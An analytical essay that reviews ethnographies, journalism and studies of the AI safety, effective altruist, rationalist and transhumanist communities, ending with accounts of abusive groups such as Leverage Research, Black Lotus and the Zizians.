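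Web forums attract people who want to discuss the dangers of AI without being mocked for it. Ahmed has met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. Forum members post research that no journal has reviewed, and others quickly build on it because they think there is little time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who worry about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may also have lost some of its strengths. LessWrong readers vote on posts, and established users' votes count for more, so newcomers soon learn which ideas the regulars respect. This voting can entrench shared assumptions, but it can also reward a good objection, as Chivers hoped. The voting rules alone don't show which happens more often.

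Forecasts draw people into AI safety by giving them a deadline. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away can finish a doctorate in another subject, while someone who expects it in five may change career this year. Forecasts also turn opinions into numbers that are easy to repeat. According to Ahmed, the community has set up think tanks and polling organisations that measure how many people think AI will kill everyone and pass the results to journalists and policymakers. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at a forum on AI for their p(doom), the probability they gave to catastrophe. Polls are evidence of what people fear, not of how dangerous AI is, and that evidence is circular if the respondents took their fears from earlier forecasts.

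But a dated forecast can also prove wrong. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up, and whether they would make a new excuse. The earliest of those dates is 2027. Ahmed herself called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and dismissed much of the alarm about AI as hype, but AI's progress since then has fit the forecasters' views better than hers.

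Research money brings in people who may not share the community's beliefs. Ahmed found that some computer science professors used money from the FTX Future Fund, which they thought of as an ordinary grant, to buy themselves out of a term's teaching. Their work still adds to the field's authority. This counts against the idea that everyone in AI safety is a believer, but it also shows how a funder can extend a movement's influence without converting anyone.

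Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how well alignment researchers check one another's results. None of the ten alignment papers in the pilot study cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside test of its central claim. The sample is so small that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per cent. It is also weaker evidence of poor checking than it first appears, because a paper announcing a new finding can seldom cite a replication of it, and the pilot included no other AI papers for comparison. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks, which is some evidence against the charge that community members treat doubt as a defect.

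*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values. These papers relied instead on preferences, such as which of two answers a person likes better. The review suggests that the field may assume, without examining it, that preferences reflect values. But someone may prefer a flattering answer to an honest one and still value honesty. The review also warns that as AI models replace people as judges of other models, people lose a way to contest the result. Companies across the industry train models on preferences, however, so relying on them may be a habit of machine learning in general rather than of the AI safety community.

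Prize competitions can reach people who have never read the forums, but the organisers choose the question and decide what counts as a good answer. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It was willing to pay for a change in either direction, which a group with a closed doctrine would be unlikely to do. Still, entrants had to argue for a change in the fund's probabilities, and the fund would judge whether they had succeeded. FTX collapsed before the competition closed.

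Ahmed is most critical of how these ideas spread. She told Hendrix that people on the forums have advised one another to leave out or play down a project's links with effective altruism. She gave no examples, but Gleiberman's documents contain similar advice about extinction risk. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, some of whom may arrive with their views on AI already formed. She also estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Her co-author Klaudia Jaźwińska thinks this distorts the public's picture of expert opinion. It may, but the lists are meant to measure influence, and Ahmed herself argues that the AI safety community has a great deal of it.

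### Technoscientific worldmaking

Taillandier and colleagues combined three projects that they had begun separately, on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. The AI safety part draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and on 15 later ones. The first 46 came from research for a history of transhumanism, so the interviewees included transhumanists and scholars of existential risk as well as effective altruists.

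Scholars have called what effective altruists do "technoscientific worldmaking". Effective altruists decide whose welfare counts, whether that of the global poor, animals or people not yet born. They devise measures to compare very different problems, and use the results to fund technology and reshape fields of research. This also influences what other people regard as a world problem.

Max Dalton's 2015 research for Giving What We Can is a small example of an outsider redrawing a category that specialists used to set priorities. Global health campaigners had used the label "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish illnesses such as leprosy and dengue from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which attracted more money. Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on these diseases. He counted malaria, tuberculosis and HIV as neglected too, because they were still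 underfunded compared with other diseases. Giving What We Can used his work to justify its ranking of charities.

Specialists sometimes resented this. A scientist who worked on cultured meat complained of "dogmatic thinking" among effective altruists, though he welcomed their money. Yet the effective altruists the researchers interviewed often doubted their own figures. One said the huge expected values in longtermist arguments were "kind of like magic numbers". Another described expensive randomised trials that found barely any effect, and thought people in the movement had grown "tired of that level of rigour".

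The health figures could be proved wrong. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming after serious errors were found in the data behind it, and the treatment turned out to be less effective than the charity had thought. Estimates of AI risk can't be checked this way, because nobody can run a trial of human extinction. Taillandier and colleagues argue that effective altruists use this uncertainty to justify funding, since a cause that might save everyone can look worthwhile even if nobody knows whether the work will succeed.

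In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI although he agreed with many of its controversial views. He knew little about AI research, so he looked to better-informed people, few of whom endorsed the institute. In 2015 his organisation reversed its position on both MIRI and AI safety. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had helped persuade him that there was no field of experts on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had thought harder about those risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, including $14 million to MIRI.

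Karnofsky changed his mind and explained why in public, as rationalists say people should, but he also changed the standard of proof. In 2011 he counted the lack of expert support against MIRI, but four years later he treated the supposed lack of experts as a point in its favour. Open Philanthropy began its inquiry by talking informally with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public, so it was likely to hear agreement. He may well have judged the danger correctly, since a new risk will have few established experts, but the same reasoning could lead a funder to back any group of self-taught enthusiasts.

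Two interviewees from computer science described AI safety as a moral choice. A graduate student had rejected the arguments because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much it matters that future people exist and live well. A professor said that he might work on AI safety if he were "a better person", but that he would lose his funding and have to support fewer students. Money and respectability kept him out of the field despite his sympathy for it, whereas Ahmed noticed the opposite pressure after the Future Fund began making grants.

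In one of these interviews, a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute explained how longtermist calculations had made work on malaria and deworming look less worthwhile. He said he hoped this wasn't "the fad of a weird longtermist cult" and that the movement was following the evidence. He could voice this worry to a stranger, so he wasn't bound by a doctrine that forbids doubt, though he was still working at the institute.

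Taillandier and colleagues trace the movement's disputes to two opposed ideals of philanthropy. Under the decentralised ideal, individual donors and entrepreneurs back risky projects such as cultured meat on their own judgement, hoping for a technological breakthrough that transforms society. Under the technocratic ideal, experts measure what works and improve the world step by step, as with malaria nets. AI safety involves both, because Karnofsky made an entrepreneur's bet and Open Philanthropy then paid for academic research that might produce the experts the field lacked. The two ideals therefore describe the tension well but don't predict which side a given person will take. Open Philanthropy accommodates the disagreement through "worldview diversification", its policy of dividing its money among causes that depend on different moral assumptions.

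The researchers conclude that effective altruism treats existing social and market power as the best route to change, and they don't defend the movement. They found people working toward different goals, whereas Ahmed's team found people and institutions reinforcing one another.

### Agreement or conflict?

The two teams found different amounts of conflict mostly because they studied different groups. Taillandier and colleagues asked how effective altruists choose between causes, and much of the conflict they report is over whether AI should be funded at all. Ahmed's team studied a community whose members mostly agreed already that it should.

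Ahmed's team defined the community by its interest in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, so its members were bound to share some assumptions, which also made agreement more likely. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple, broader view that AI safety covers any research meant to reduce harm from AI, including work on biased hiring software. They argue that this view conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field often talk.

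The difference is partly due to method. People may be more willing to admit in a confidential interview than in a grant application that their figures are magic numbers. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. But written sources can also show disagreement, and Gleiberman found plenty of it on the forums.

Most of Taillandier's interviews took place before FTX's money arrived in 2022 and before ChatGPT made AI risk a public issue. The field could have become more united afterwards, and the article by Taillandier and colleagues can't show whether the conflict faded, because it doesn't separate the later interviews from the earlier ones. But *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports 17 interviews with experts in the field, describes more division than outsiders might expect, so the early dates matter less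 than they seem to.

Both teams could also be right about the same people. Two members may argue fiercely on a forum about whether AGI will arrive in five years or thirty, and each may change the other's mind. The argument still strengthens their shared belief that AGI is coming and that its date is worth estimating. Members would then be open to evidence on the details of the doctrine, but their central beliefs would be harder to change. Neither study shows how much harder, because neither followed the same members over several years to see which beliefs they gave up when the evidence changed.

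More recent academic work includes little fieldwork of that kind. In *AI going rogue?* (2025), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil review the tacit assumptions in writing on existential risk. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) combines a survey with interviews, and three of its authors are involved in technical AI safety. But it examines how well research on people fits into AI safety and ethics, not how AI safety researchers work together. Ahmed's separate project on alignment work comes closer to that. She took her question from the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of an earlier kind of AI in the 1980s and 1990s and asked what people think they are doing when they say they are doing AI.

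## Immersion among transhumanists, cryonicists and singularitarians

Many ideas in AI safety first circulated among people who hoped to live for centuries, settle space or copy their minds into computers. Journalists and anthropologists have spent time with these people for more than thirty years, and most compare what they found with religion rather than with cults. The comparison is mainly about belief, and even an exact match between AI forecasts and scripture would not show whether anyone controls the forecasters.

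### From frozen bodies to friendly AI

The science writer Ed Regis published one of the earliest of these books, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, in 1990. Publishers Weekly's review calls it hilarious but sympathetic, and says its subjects wanted to revive the frozen dead with microscopic robots and beam human minds to distant galaxies. Reason's review, *Weird Science* (1991), quotes Regis's definition of the transhuman condition, which people will reach when they "have gone everywhere, done all things, and so on". The reviewer had to keep reminding himself that scientists have often come to accept harebrained schemes.

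Rheingold, in *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition*, wrote of "technology cults" and cheerfully admitted that his own magazine, Whole Earth Review, had helped spread their beliefs. He applied the phrase to a list of ideas, from cryonics to space colonies, rather than to a group with a leader. The people Regis described didn't feel mocked. Keith Henson, one of them, told an online forum that Regis didn't want cryonics for himself but didn't doubt that cryonicists were serious (Morris and Henson, 1992).

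The book is useful here mainly for the people Regis met. A writer for The New Atlantis recommends it as a record of the network behind today's transhumanism, including Henson, who co-founded the L5 Society to promote space colonies, and Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology. According to CASTAC's *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, L5 Society meetings brought space enthusiasts together with cryonicists and people who wanted to upload minds. Drexler included a chapter on cryonics in his 1986 nanotechnology book and co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote nanotechnology.

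Yudkowsky came out of this network. He founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, with support from people he had met at Foresight, and met Peter Thiel at a Foresight dinner in 2005. So cryonics and AI safety are connected through particular people and meetings, which is a stronger link than similar ideas alone.

### Two visitors in Berkeley

Sam Frank described those meetings in *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015). Frank, a democratic socialist, had been at the Occupy Wall Street protests in 2011 and felt for months that his ordinary life was on hold. In June 2013 he went to a conference on "cybernetic immortality" in New York, where he met Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute. Vassar described several countdowns to the collapse of civilisation, including one that ended in an uncontrollable AI. Frank calls him an "eschatologist", a student of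 the end of the world, among acolytes of eternal life.

A month later Frank interviewed Yudkowsky at MIRI. A student interrupted to ask Yudkowsky to sign a copy of his *Harry Potter* story and add the words "I am who I am", which are close to what God tells Moses from the burning bush. Yudkowsky signed. Frank doesn't say whether the student was joking.

Frank then attended a long-weekend CFAR workshop at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley. In the closing speech, Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, wept with gratitude that people could now learn how their own minds work, which earlier generations couldn't do. A participant had written "i am not alone" on a note on the wall. This sounds like a revival meeting, though one of Frank's roommates, a Google scientist, had come on a whim and wondered aloud whether effective, rational people would be there at all.

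Frank also met Benja, a German student who thought humanity had only about a 30 per cent chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion. Part of him still thought this was "crazy talk", but he had accepted the probabilities. He evidently saw this as following an argument against his instincts, though a critic could call it faith. He openly told a reporter about his doubts.

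The best evidence in the article about doctrine comes from a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, in which 89.3 per cent of the 1,636 respondents were atheist or agnostic. Asked which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out at least 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, respondents put unfriendly AI third, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse. The site had been running for four years, and its readers as a group still didn't rank these risks in the same order as its founder.

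Frank saw Geoff Anders, who taught a class at the workshop, leave early on the Saturday to supervise a sleep experiment that some staff of his organisation, Leverage Research, were conducting on themselves. They slept for three hours at night and took three twenty-minute naps, a total of four hours. They may have volunteered gladly, but the experiment bears on control because their employer was overseeing how much they slept, though it had nothing to do with prophecy.

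The Rose Garden Inn has since become Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre. In *Call Them Rationalists*, befriendjamin, a writer staying there, reports that people in the building widely deride Frank's article. He thinks Frank's descriptions of ill-fitting jackets and bad posture make the rationalists look alien, and he suspects they are meant as mockery. He objects to the article's tone but doesn't dispute what Frank says happened.

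Mark O'Connell, an Irish literary critic, visited MIRI for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017), soon after Nate Soares became its executive director. Soares, who had left a lucrative job at Google, told O'Connell that fewer than ten people in the world were working full-time on AI safety, that four of them were in the building, and that he expected AI to kill him and everyone else. In *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (2017), an essay adapted from the book, O'Connell admits that he wavered between thinking the whole idea a "ludicrous binary eschatology", in which bad code would destroy humanity or good code would save it, and being convinced that Soares was right.

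O'Connell also says he is a pessimist by temperament and that forecasts of doom appealed to him more than promises of redemption, so his moods are weak evidence either way. He sometimes reads too much into small things. When Soares said that doom was the "default path" without people like him, O'Connell traced the phrase to computer operating systems and concluded that this was exactly the apocalypse a programmer would imagine. Soares may have used the phrase only to mean what would happen if nobody intervened.

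O'Connell then visited Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell explained the danger through the myth of King Midas, who wanted to turn chosen things into gold but asked that everything he touched turn to gold, which included his food and his daughter. A powerful machine told to eliminate cancer might likewise kill every species that can develop it. The technical problem is how to state a goal precisely enough.

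### The fear of death

O'Connell built his book around his own fear of death, which had grown stronger when his son was born. In *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (The Millions, 2017), he said he sympathised with the transhumanists' complaint that people have to die. He had been spending time with Catholic priests for another project, and thought this was why he noticed so many connections with religion. He admitted that he had no scientific training and worried that he couldn't judge the claims he was hearing. This helps explain why the book compares the transhumanists' beliefs with older ones more often than it tests them.

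Many of O'Connell's subjects had personal reasons for hating death. Olga Rachello, in The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists*, cites the transhumanist artist Natasha Vita-More, who had a dangerous ectopic pregnancy, and Zoltan Istvan, who nearly stepped on a land mine in Vietnam. Vita-More's husband, Max More, showed O'Connell where Alcor, a cryonics company in Arizona, stores its clients' bodies and severed heads. The company calls the heads "cephalons", a term from zoology. Beckman, in Literary Review, complains that too many chapters follow the same formula: O'Connell questions a man with odd beliefs, then finds reassurance in his own baby son. But Beckman praises O'Connell for treating these men fairly.

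Fear of death explains an interest in cryonics better than it explains a fear of AI. People who are afraid of dying can find hope in cryonics, but little comfort in believing that a machine will kill them and their children. O'Connell suspected that AI researchers found a different consolation in imagining themselves as the heroes on whom the species depends, which may be true of some of them. He told Vice that he had a more modest worry about what his son would do when AI had taken all the jobs.

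The hope of defeating death had attracted large investors by the time the journalist and social scientist Aleks Krotoski wrote *The Immortalists* (Penguin, 23 October 2025). The publisher says the people she met include effective altruists, moguls and scientists who study ageing. New Scientist's review highlights her term "engineer's syndrome", the belief that any complex problem can be solved like an engineering one.

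In *Big tech's futile attempt to kill death*, Smith-Ruiu (2025) discusses another writer's work. He takes her main claim to be that immortalism is a "political theology", because its most influential believers want to reshape government around their interests. In her portrait of the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, he finds sermons, merchandise and an audience moved by the promise that death could become optional. He also notes that immortalism differs from many older practices. The Sakha people of Siberia, for example, keep carved figures that house the spirits of dead relatives, whereas Silicon Valley's immortalists want to stay conscious themselves.

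Krotoski also wrote about the group in this literature that comes closest to the popular idea of a cult. Its three founders, Charles, Bernadeane and James, said a "cellular awakening" had made them physically immortal. In *The immortality cult, cryonics, and the Arizona way of death*, Grossman recalls appearing with them on a British television programme, where somebody asked whether they were leading a cult. Another guest suggested that they make wills in her favour, since they would never die, and they were "oddly resistant". Charles and Bernadeane have since died. James Strole now directs RAADfest, a longevity conference that the group, renamed People Unlimited, helped to found.

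Their claim was unusually easy to refute, and it turned out to be false. Most cryonicists claim only that future doctors might revive them, which nobody can refute yet. For a doctoral ethnography, Cohen (2021) did fieldwork with People Unlimited, Alcor and RAADfest, and thanks both past and current members of People Unlimited. Including past members is useful when studying a group of this kind, because they can speak about pressure that a visiting journalist wouldn't see.

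*The I-word*, a University of Bergen study based on fieldwork at the European cryonics company Tomorrow, reports that most of the members interviewed wanted to live long but not for ever. They had signed up because they wanted to choose when their lives ended. Calling them an immortality cult would misrepresent what they hoped for.

### What the anthropologists found

The Dutch anthropologist Dorien Zandbergen spent 12 months in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2005 and 2008, moving between hackers and followers of New Age spirituality. She went to conferences and to Burning Man, a desert festival that draws both groups. In Savage Minds' *Hackers, Hippies, and the Techno-Spiritualities of Silicon Valley*, she explains that a magazine editor coined the term "New Edge" in the late 1980s for the overlap between them. People in both camps expected all intelligence to eventually fuse into one.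 But they also criticized each other, the hackers objecting to the New Agers' woolly thinking and the New Agers to the hackers' excessive rationality.

Her most useful finding is what she calls "double consciousness". People at Burning Man knew that the festival was artificial and that they were partly pretending, but threw themselves into it anyway. Many had read anthropology and could analyse their own rituals. A visitor who inferred their beliefs from their rituals would have misread them, and could make the same mistake at a Secular Solstice. Her finding doesn't fit Soares, who changed his career because he meant what he said.

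Abou Farman wrote about the Singularity Institute in a 2010 essay for Maisonneuve, which describes Yudkowsky as a "convivial prodigy" who speaks in highly formal sentences. In *Abou Farman* (2010), a futurist blogger called the essay a must-read but objected to its dismissive asides. According to *Speculative Matter*, in Cultural Anthropology, Farman's fieldwork covered three American attempts to escape death: cryonics, research into ageing, and AI. In *Biopolitics In Extremis*, Langford considers Farman's book *On Not Dying* (2020) less an ethnography than an analysis of secular ideas about death, and says most of the people in it stand for intellectual positions.

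Farman's central argument starts from his subjects' belief that everything, including the mind, is information. If a person is a pattern of information, someone whose frozen brain preserves the pattern isn't quite dead, and a computer that runs the pattern is a living person. Some of his subjects go further and expect intelligence to spread until the universe can think. In this way, people who distrust religion come to see a purpose in the universe without invoking God.

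Farman denies that this is religion in disguise. Jon Bialecki, an anthropologist who reviewed the book in *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* (Public Books), explains the point by comparing it to property law, where someone who occupies empty land for long enough can come to own it. On this account, secular thinkers pushed religion away from questions of death and purpose, left those questions unaddressed, and have now taken them up themselves.

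Anya Bernstein's *The Future of Immortality* (2019) suggests that some of what Farman saw was specific to America. She spent a year and a half among transhumanists in Moscow, starting in the summer of 2013. An article on American cryonics had led her to expect libertarians who saw freezing as an investment in themselves. Instead, customers of the Moscow company KrioRus usually froze their relatives first, and sometimes their pets. The cryonicists told her that the state ought to offer the service to everyone, like medical insurance.

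They sent Bernstein to meet the followers of Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Orthodox librarian who taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all the dead. One of them, the scholar Svetlana Semenova, refused to be frozen because she didn't want to come back with only a chosen few. In Kuchinov's interview *Anya Bernstein*, Bernstein recalls the Fedorovians taking about fifteen minutes to teach a group of transhumanists, including a committed atheist, to pronounce "apocatastasis", the doctrine that everyone will be saved, even the devil.

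The Fedorovians and the transhumanists argue constantly and need each other's company. Both want to abolish death, but the Fedorovians expect a Christian transfiguration, while many of the transhumanists expect only better biology. Bernstein finds apocalyptic themes in Russia too, but thinks the mostly American scholars who call transhumanism an apocalyptic "techno-religion" are somewhat mistaken.

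Bialecki's own book, *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), is a study of Mormon transhumanists, whose association began in Utah. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, summarises it as finding that Mormon and transhumanist ideas "rhyme". Mormons teach that human beings can become gods, and transhumanists hope to become something similar. Both also imagine raising the dead. The association's members recognise these resemblances and deliberately build on them, so the religious side of their transhumanism isn't hidden. The resemblances prove little on their own, though, because most people in either group don't belong to the other.

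### Does an apocalyptic story make a belief religious?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known case for the comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In Jewish and Christian apocalypses, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect God to replace it with a perfect one, where they will live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in the ideas of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. For them, the mortal body is corrupt, mind uploading provides the purified body, and machine intelligence creates the new world. Becker's charge that the technologists hold a faith relies on much the same pattern.

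Beth Singler, an anthropologist who has done fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and people who expect a singularity, pays as much attention to their despair as to their hope. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. It imagines a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. Singler compares this with Pascal's wager, which it strikingly resembles. The wager holds that it is prudent to believe in God because hell would be far worse than the inconvenience of piety. The basilisk was hardly the community's creed, since Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, but the ban made it look like a heresy.

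Farman objects that Geraci's approach leaves out what is new in transhumanism, including its technologies and its ideas about what a person is. A shared story can also easily mislead, as a journalist found when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he recalls that the interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Both men expected a singularity, but Yudkowsky did not follow Kurzweil or anyone else.

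A belief can also have an apocalyptic shape without being religious or false. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Like an apocalyptic prophecy, their warning described a hidden wrong, a coming disaster from the sky and a way to be saved by changing in time. They were right, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. Whether such a belief is religious depends on how people hold it, as with Becker's charge of faith.

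The comparison can still bear on whether the forecast is true, though less than critics tend to assume. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so it is reasonable to start out sceptical of new predictions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new warning has a 1 in 50 chance of being right, which gives odds of 1:49. If someone produces evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, the odds rise to 20:49, a probability of about 29 per cent, which is far too high to ignore.

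If AI forecasts belong instead with scientists' warnings about new technologies, and 1 in 5 of those warnings has proved right, the same evidence moves the odds from 1:4 to 20:4, or about 83 per cent. Most of the difference between 29 and 83 per cent comes from the choice of comparison. To decide which comparison is better, people would have to examine the AI systems themselves, because a forecast's resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't settle the question.

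Vague forecasts are a bigger problem than apocalyptic ones. Vassar told Frank in 2013 that a "fairly total cultural transition" would happen between 2020 and 2035 or so. AI has changed so much since then that Vassar could already say he was right, but he could have said the same after almost any eventful fifteen years.

### What carries over to AI safety

The network itself carries over best, because people in AI safety still have personal ties to the older scenes. In *planning for preservation in the age of ai*, a LessWrong writer describes witnessing a friend's cryonics paperwork and says that a growing number of friends and relatives have made such plans. The writer works for a company that sells brain preservation, so these friends and relatives aren't a neutral sample, but they show that the two scenes still overlap.

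Some of transhumanism's values also carried over. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, before he set up the Future of Humanity Institute. Farman points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks counted it as a catastrophe if humanity survived but permanently lost the chance to become posthuman. Someone who only wants to keep people alive has no reason to count that as a catastrophe, so a newcomer to AI safety could pick up a transhumanist priority along with the term "existential risk" without noticing.

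Farman's theory of the mind as information matters less to the case for AI safety, which doesn't require a conscious machine. Russell's cancer-curing system would be just as deadly if it felt nothing. The theory is essential to uploading and to most hopes for cryonics, and philosophers such as John Searle have attacked it by arguing that more computing power doesn't amount to consciousness.

The membership has changed too. When O'Connell visited, four people in one Berkeley office made up a large part of the field, and Chivers later met much the same circle. Researchers now come from computer science departments, government and student groups, and many have never considered cryonics. Frank's workshop and Zandbergen's festival are therefore better evidence of where the field came from than of how a safety team at an AI company works today.

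Bernstein's research in Moscow suggests that cryonicists aren't libertarians by nature, although the ones whom scholars had previously described mostly were. Most of the close accounts of AI safety come from the Bay Area and England, so group houses, polyamory and a fondness for expected-value reasoning may also be local habits that people elsewhere who fear AI don't share.

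## Accounts of the groups that turned abusive or violent

People in the Bay Area also tend to form small, intense groups to study the human mind, especially their own members' minds. Some rationalists have done this with terrible results. Their history supports a position between Chivers, who decided that the community wasn't a cult, and the critics who think it is. On this view, the community as a whole is harmless, but its members have repeatedly formed small groups that went badly wrong.

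Brennan made the fullest case for this position in August 2025. Brennan calls the wider community "remarkably functional", with the usual gossip and feuds but also much mutual support, and prefers the word "dysfunctional" to "cult" for the groups that went wrong. Brennan names Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; Leverage Research, a research organisation; and the Zizians. Other groups are left unnamed for privacy, and Brennan thinks some of them produced nothing worse than bad opinions.

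### Black Lotus and Leverage Research

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, whose members took part of their philosophy from a role-playing game called *Mage: the Ascension*. They believed he understood it best, which gave him a lot of power over them. Brennan describes him as an alleged rapist, and reports sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. When a follower objected to his behaviour, Dill asked several others to speak to the objector. If three said Dill was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth.

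Dill also taught that people deceive one another constantly and do everything for selfish reasons. One interviewee thought this teaching did more harm than the drugs or the sexual violations, because it took them so long to trust anyone again. But another member had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp, and he found that he was good at managing a dozen people. He still cherishes his experiences there. Brennan thinks the group would have been fine without Dill.

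No single person was to blame at Leverage, whose staff had tried the sleep experiment that Sam Frank described. According to Brennan's interviewees, the researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and Leverage arranged their meals, transport and even their post. They were developing "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. In one exercise, "belief reporting", people resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

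Some teams at Leverage spent six hours or more "debugging" one another's minds. A trainer who broke a colleague down in one session might lie awake with panic attacks from her own sessions. Researchers also came to think that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. The word began as a metaphor, but many of them gradually started to believe in the occult. Even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic. Leverage finally split into factions that fought one another with rituals. Its teams kept their research secret from each other, so the sensible teams had little chance of noticing what the others were doing.

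### How a group goes wrong

Brennan starts with the Sequences, which seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant, successful and happy, and bring them into the small elite that shapes humanity's future. Brennan says this promise is false, and the community has no mental tricks beyond those in an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some disappointed readers then look for an authority who can keep the promise.

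The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position, for example because they were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences in the same group. Much depended on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

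Fear of AI makes this worse. People who expect human extinction but can't get a job in AI safety may decide that the most useful thing they can do is repair their own minds, or somebody else's. Dill convinced some followers that he would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that curing him was therefore worth any amount of their time or money. Caroline Ellison had reasoned similarly about staying at Alameda.

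Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing a goal even if that requires breaking rules. Brennan defends both, because rationalists worried early about Covid-19 and AI. But acting on a mistaken theory does more damage than merely believing it. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in Leverage and among the Zizians, said rationalists do let others think for them, though not the usual authorities. Someone who has rejected expert opinion has little left to check a charismatic friend's claims against.

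Brennan asked people what daily life in their groups had been like. Those from the dysfunctional groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about, for instance, whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades, while people from Benton House remembered learning to drive, scrambling thirty eggs in a wok and helping someone immigrate. Within Leverage, the team that worked on a cryptocurrency stayed closer to normal than the teams that analysed one another. CFAR also studied the mind, but it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and it dropped techniques that didn't seem to help. Brennan concludes that groups do better when they have a practical task they can clearly fail at.

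This fits the cases well, but the ten-hour conversations may be a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause, since members of a group that is already falling apart have more to talk about. Brennan's practical advice is sound in either case, because people who keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and have friends outside the group, will find it easier to leave.

The wider community sometimes added to members' isolation. Leverage's staff had to justify or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer. Brennan therefore asks rationalists to stay friends with people in such groups and to let them have ordinary conversations. Calling a group a cult, even accurately, may cut its members off from people who could help them leave.

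### What is known about the Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who studied computer science and moved to the Bay Area intending to save the world. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, writes that she wore a black cape and said her religion was Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*. She and her friends lived on boats, then in trucks on land owned by an elderly man named Curtis Lind. They came to despise mainstream rationalists and disrupted their events. LaSota rejects the name "Zizian", and her lawyers deny that she and her friends formed a cult.

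An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), links six deaths to the group, including those of two members. According to Leslie, a member stabbed Lind during a dispute over rent in 2022, and Lind shot two members, killing one. Lind survived but was stabbed to death in January 2025, when he was the main witness in the case against several members. Leslie and Brennan, writing that August, name the alleged killer as Maximilian Snyder, a programmer and former Oxford student.

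The second member to die was Ophelia Bauckholt, a German national who was shot in Vermont that January. Border Patrol agents had stopped a car that Teresa Youngblut was driving. According to the federal account in Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026), Youngblut drew a pistol and shot Agent David Maland without warning. Another agent then wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt, who he thought was trying to draw a gun. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to all four charges and could face the death penalty.

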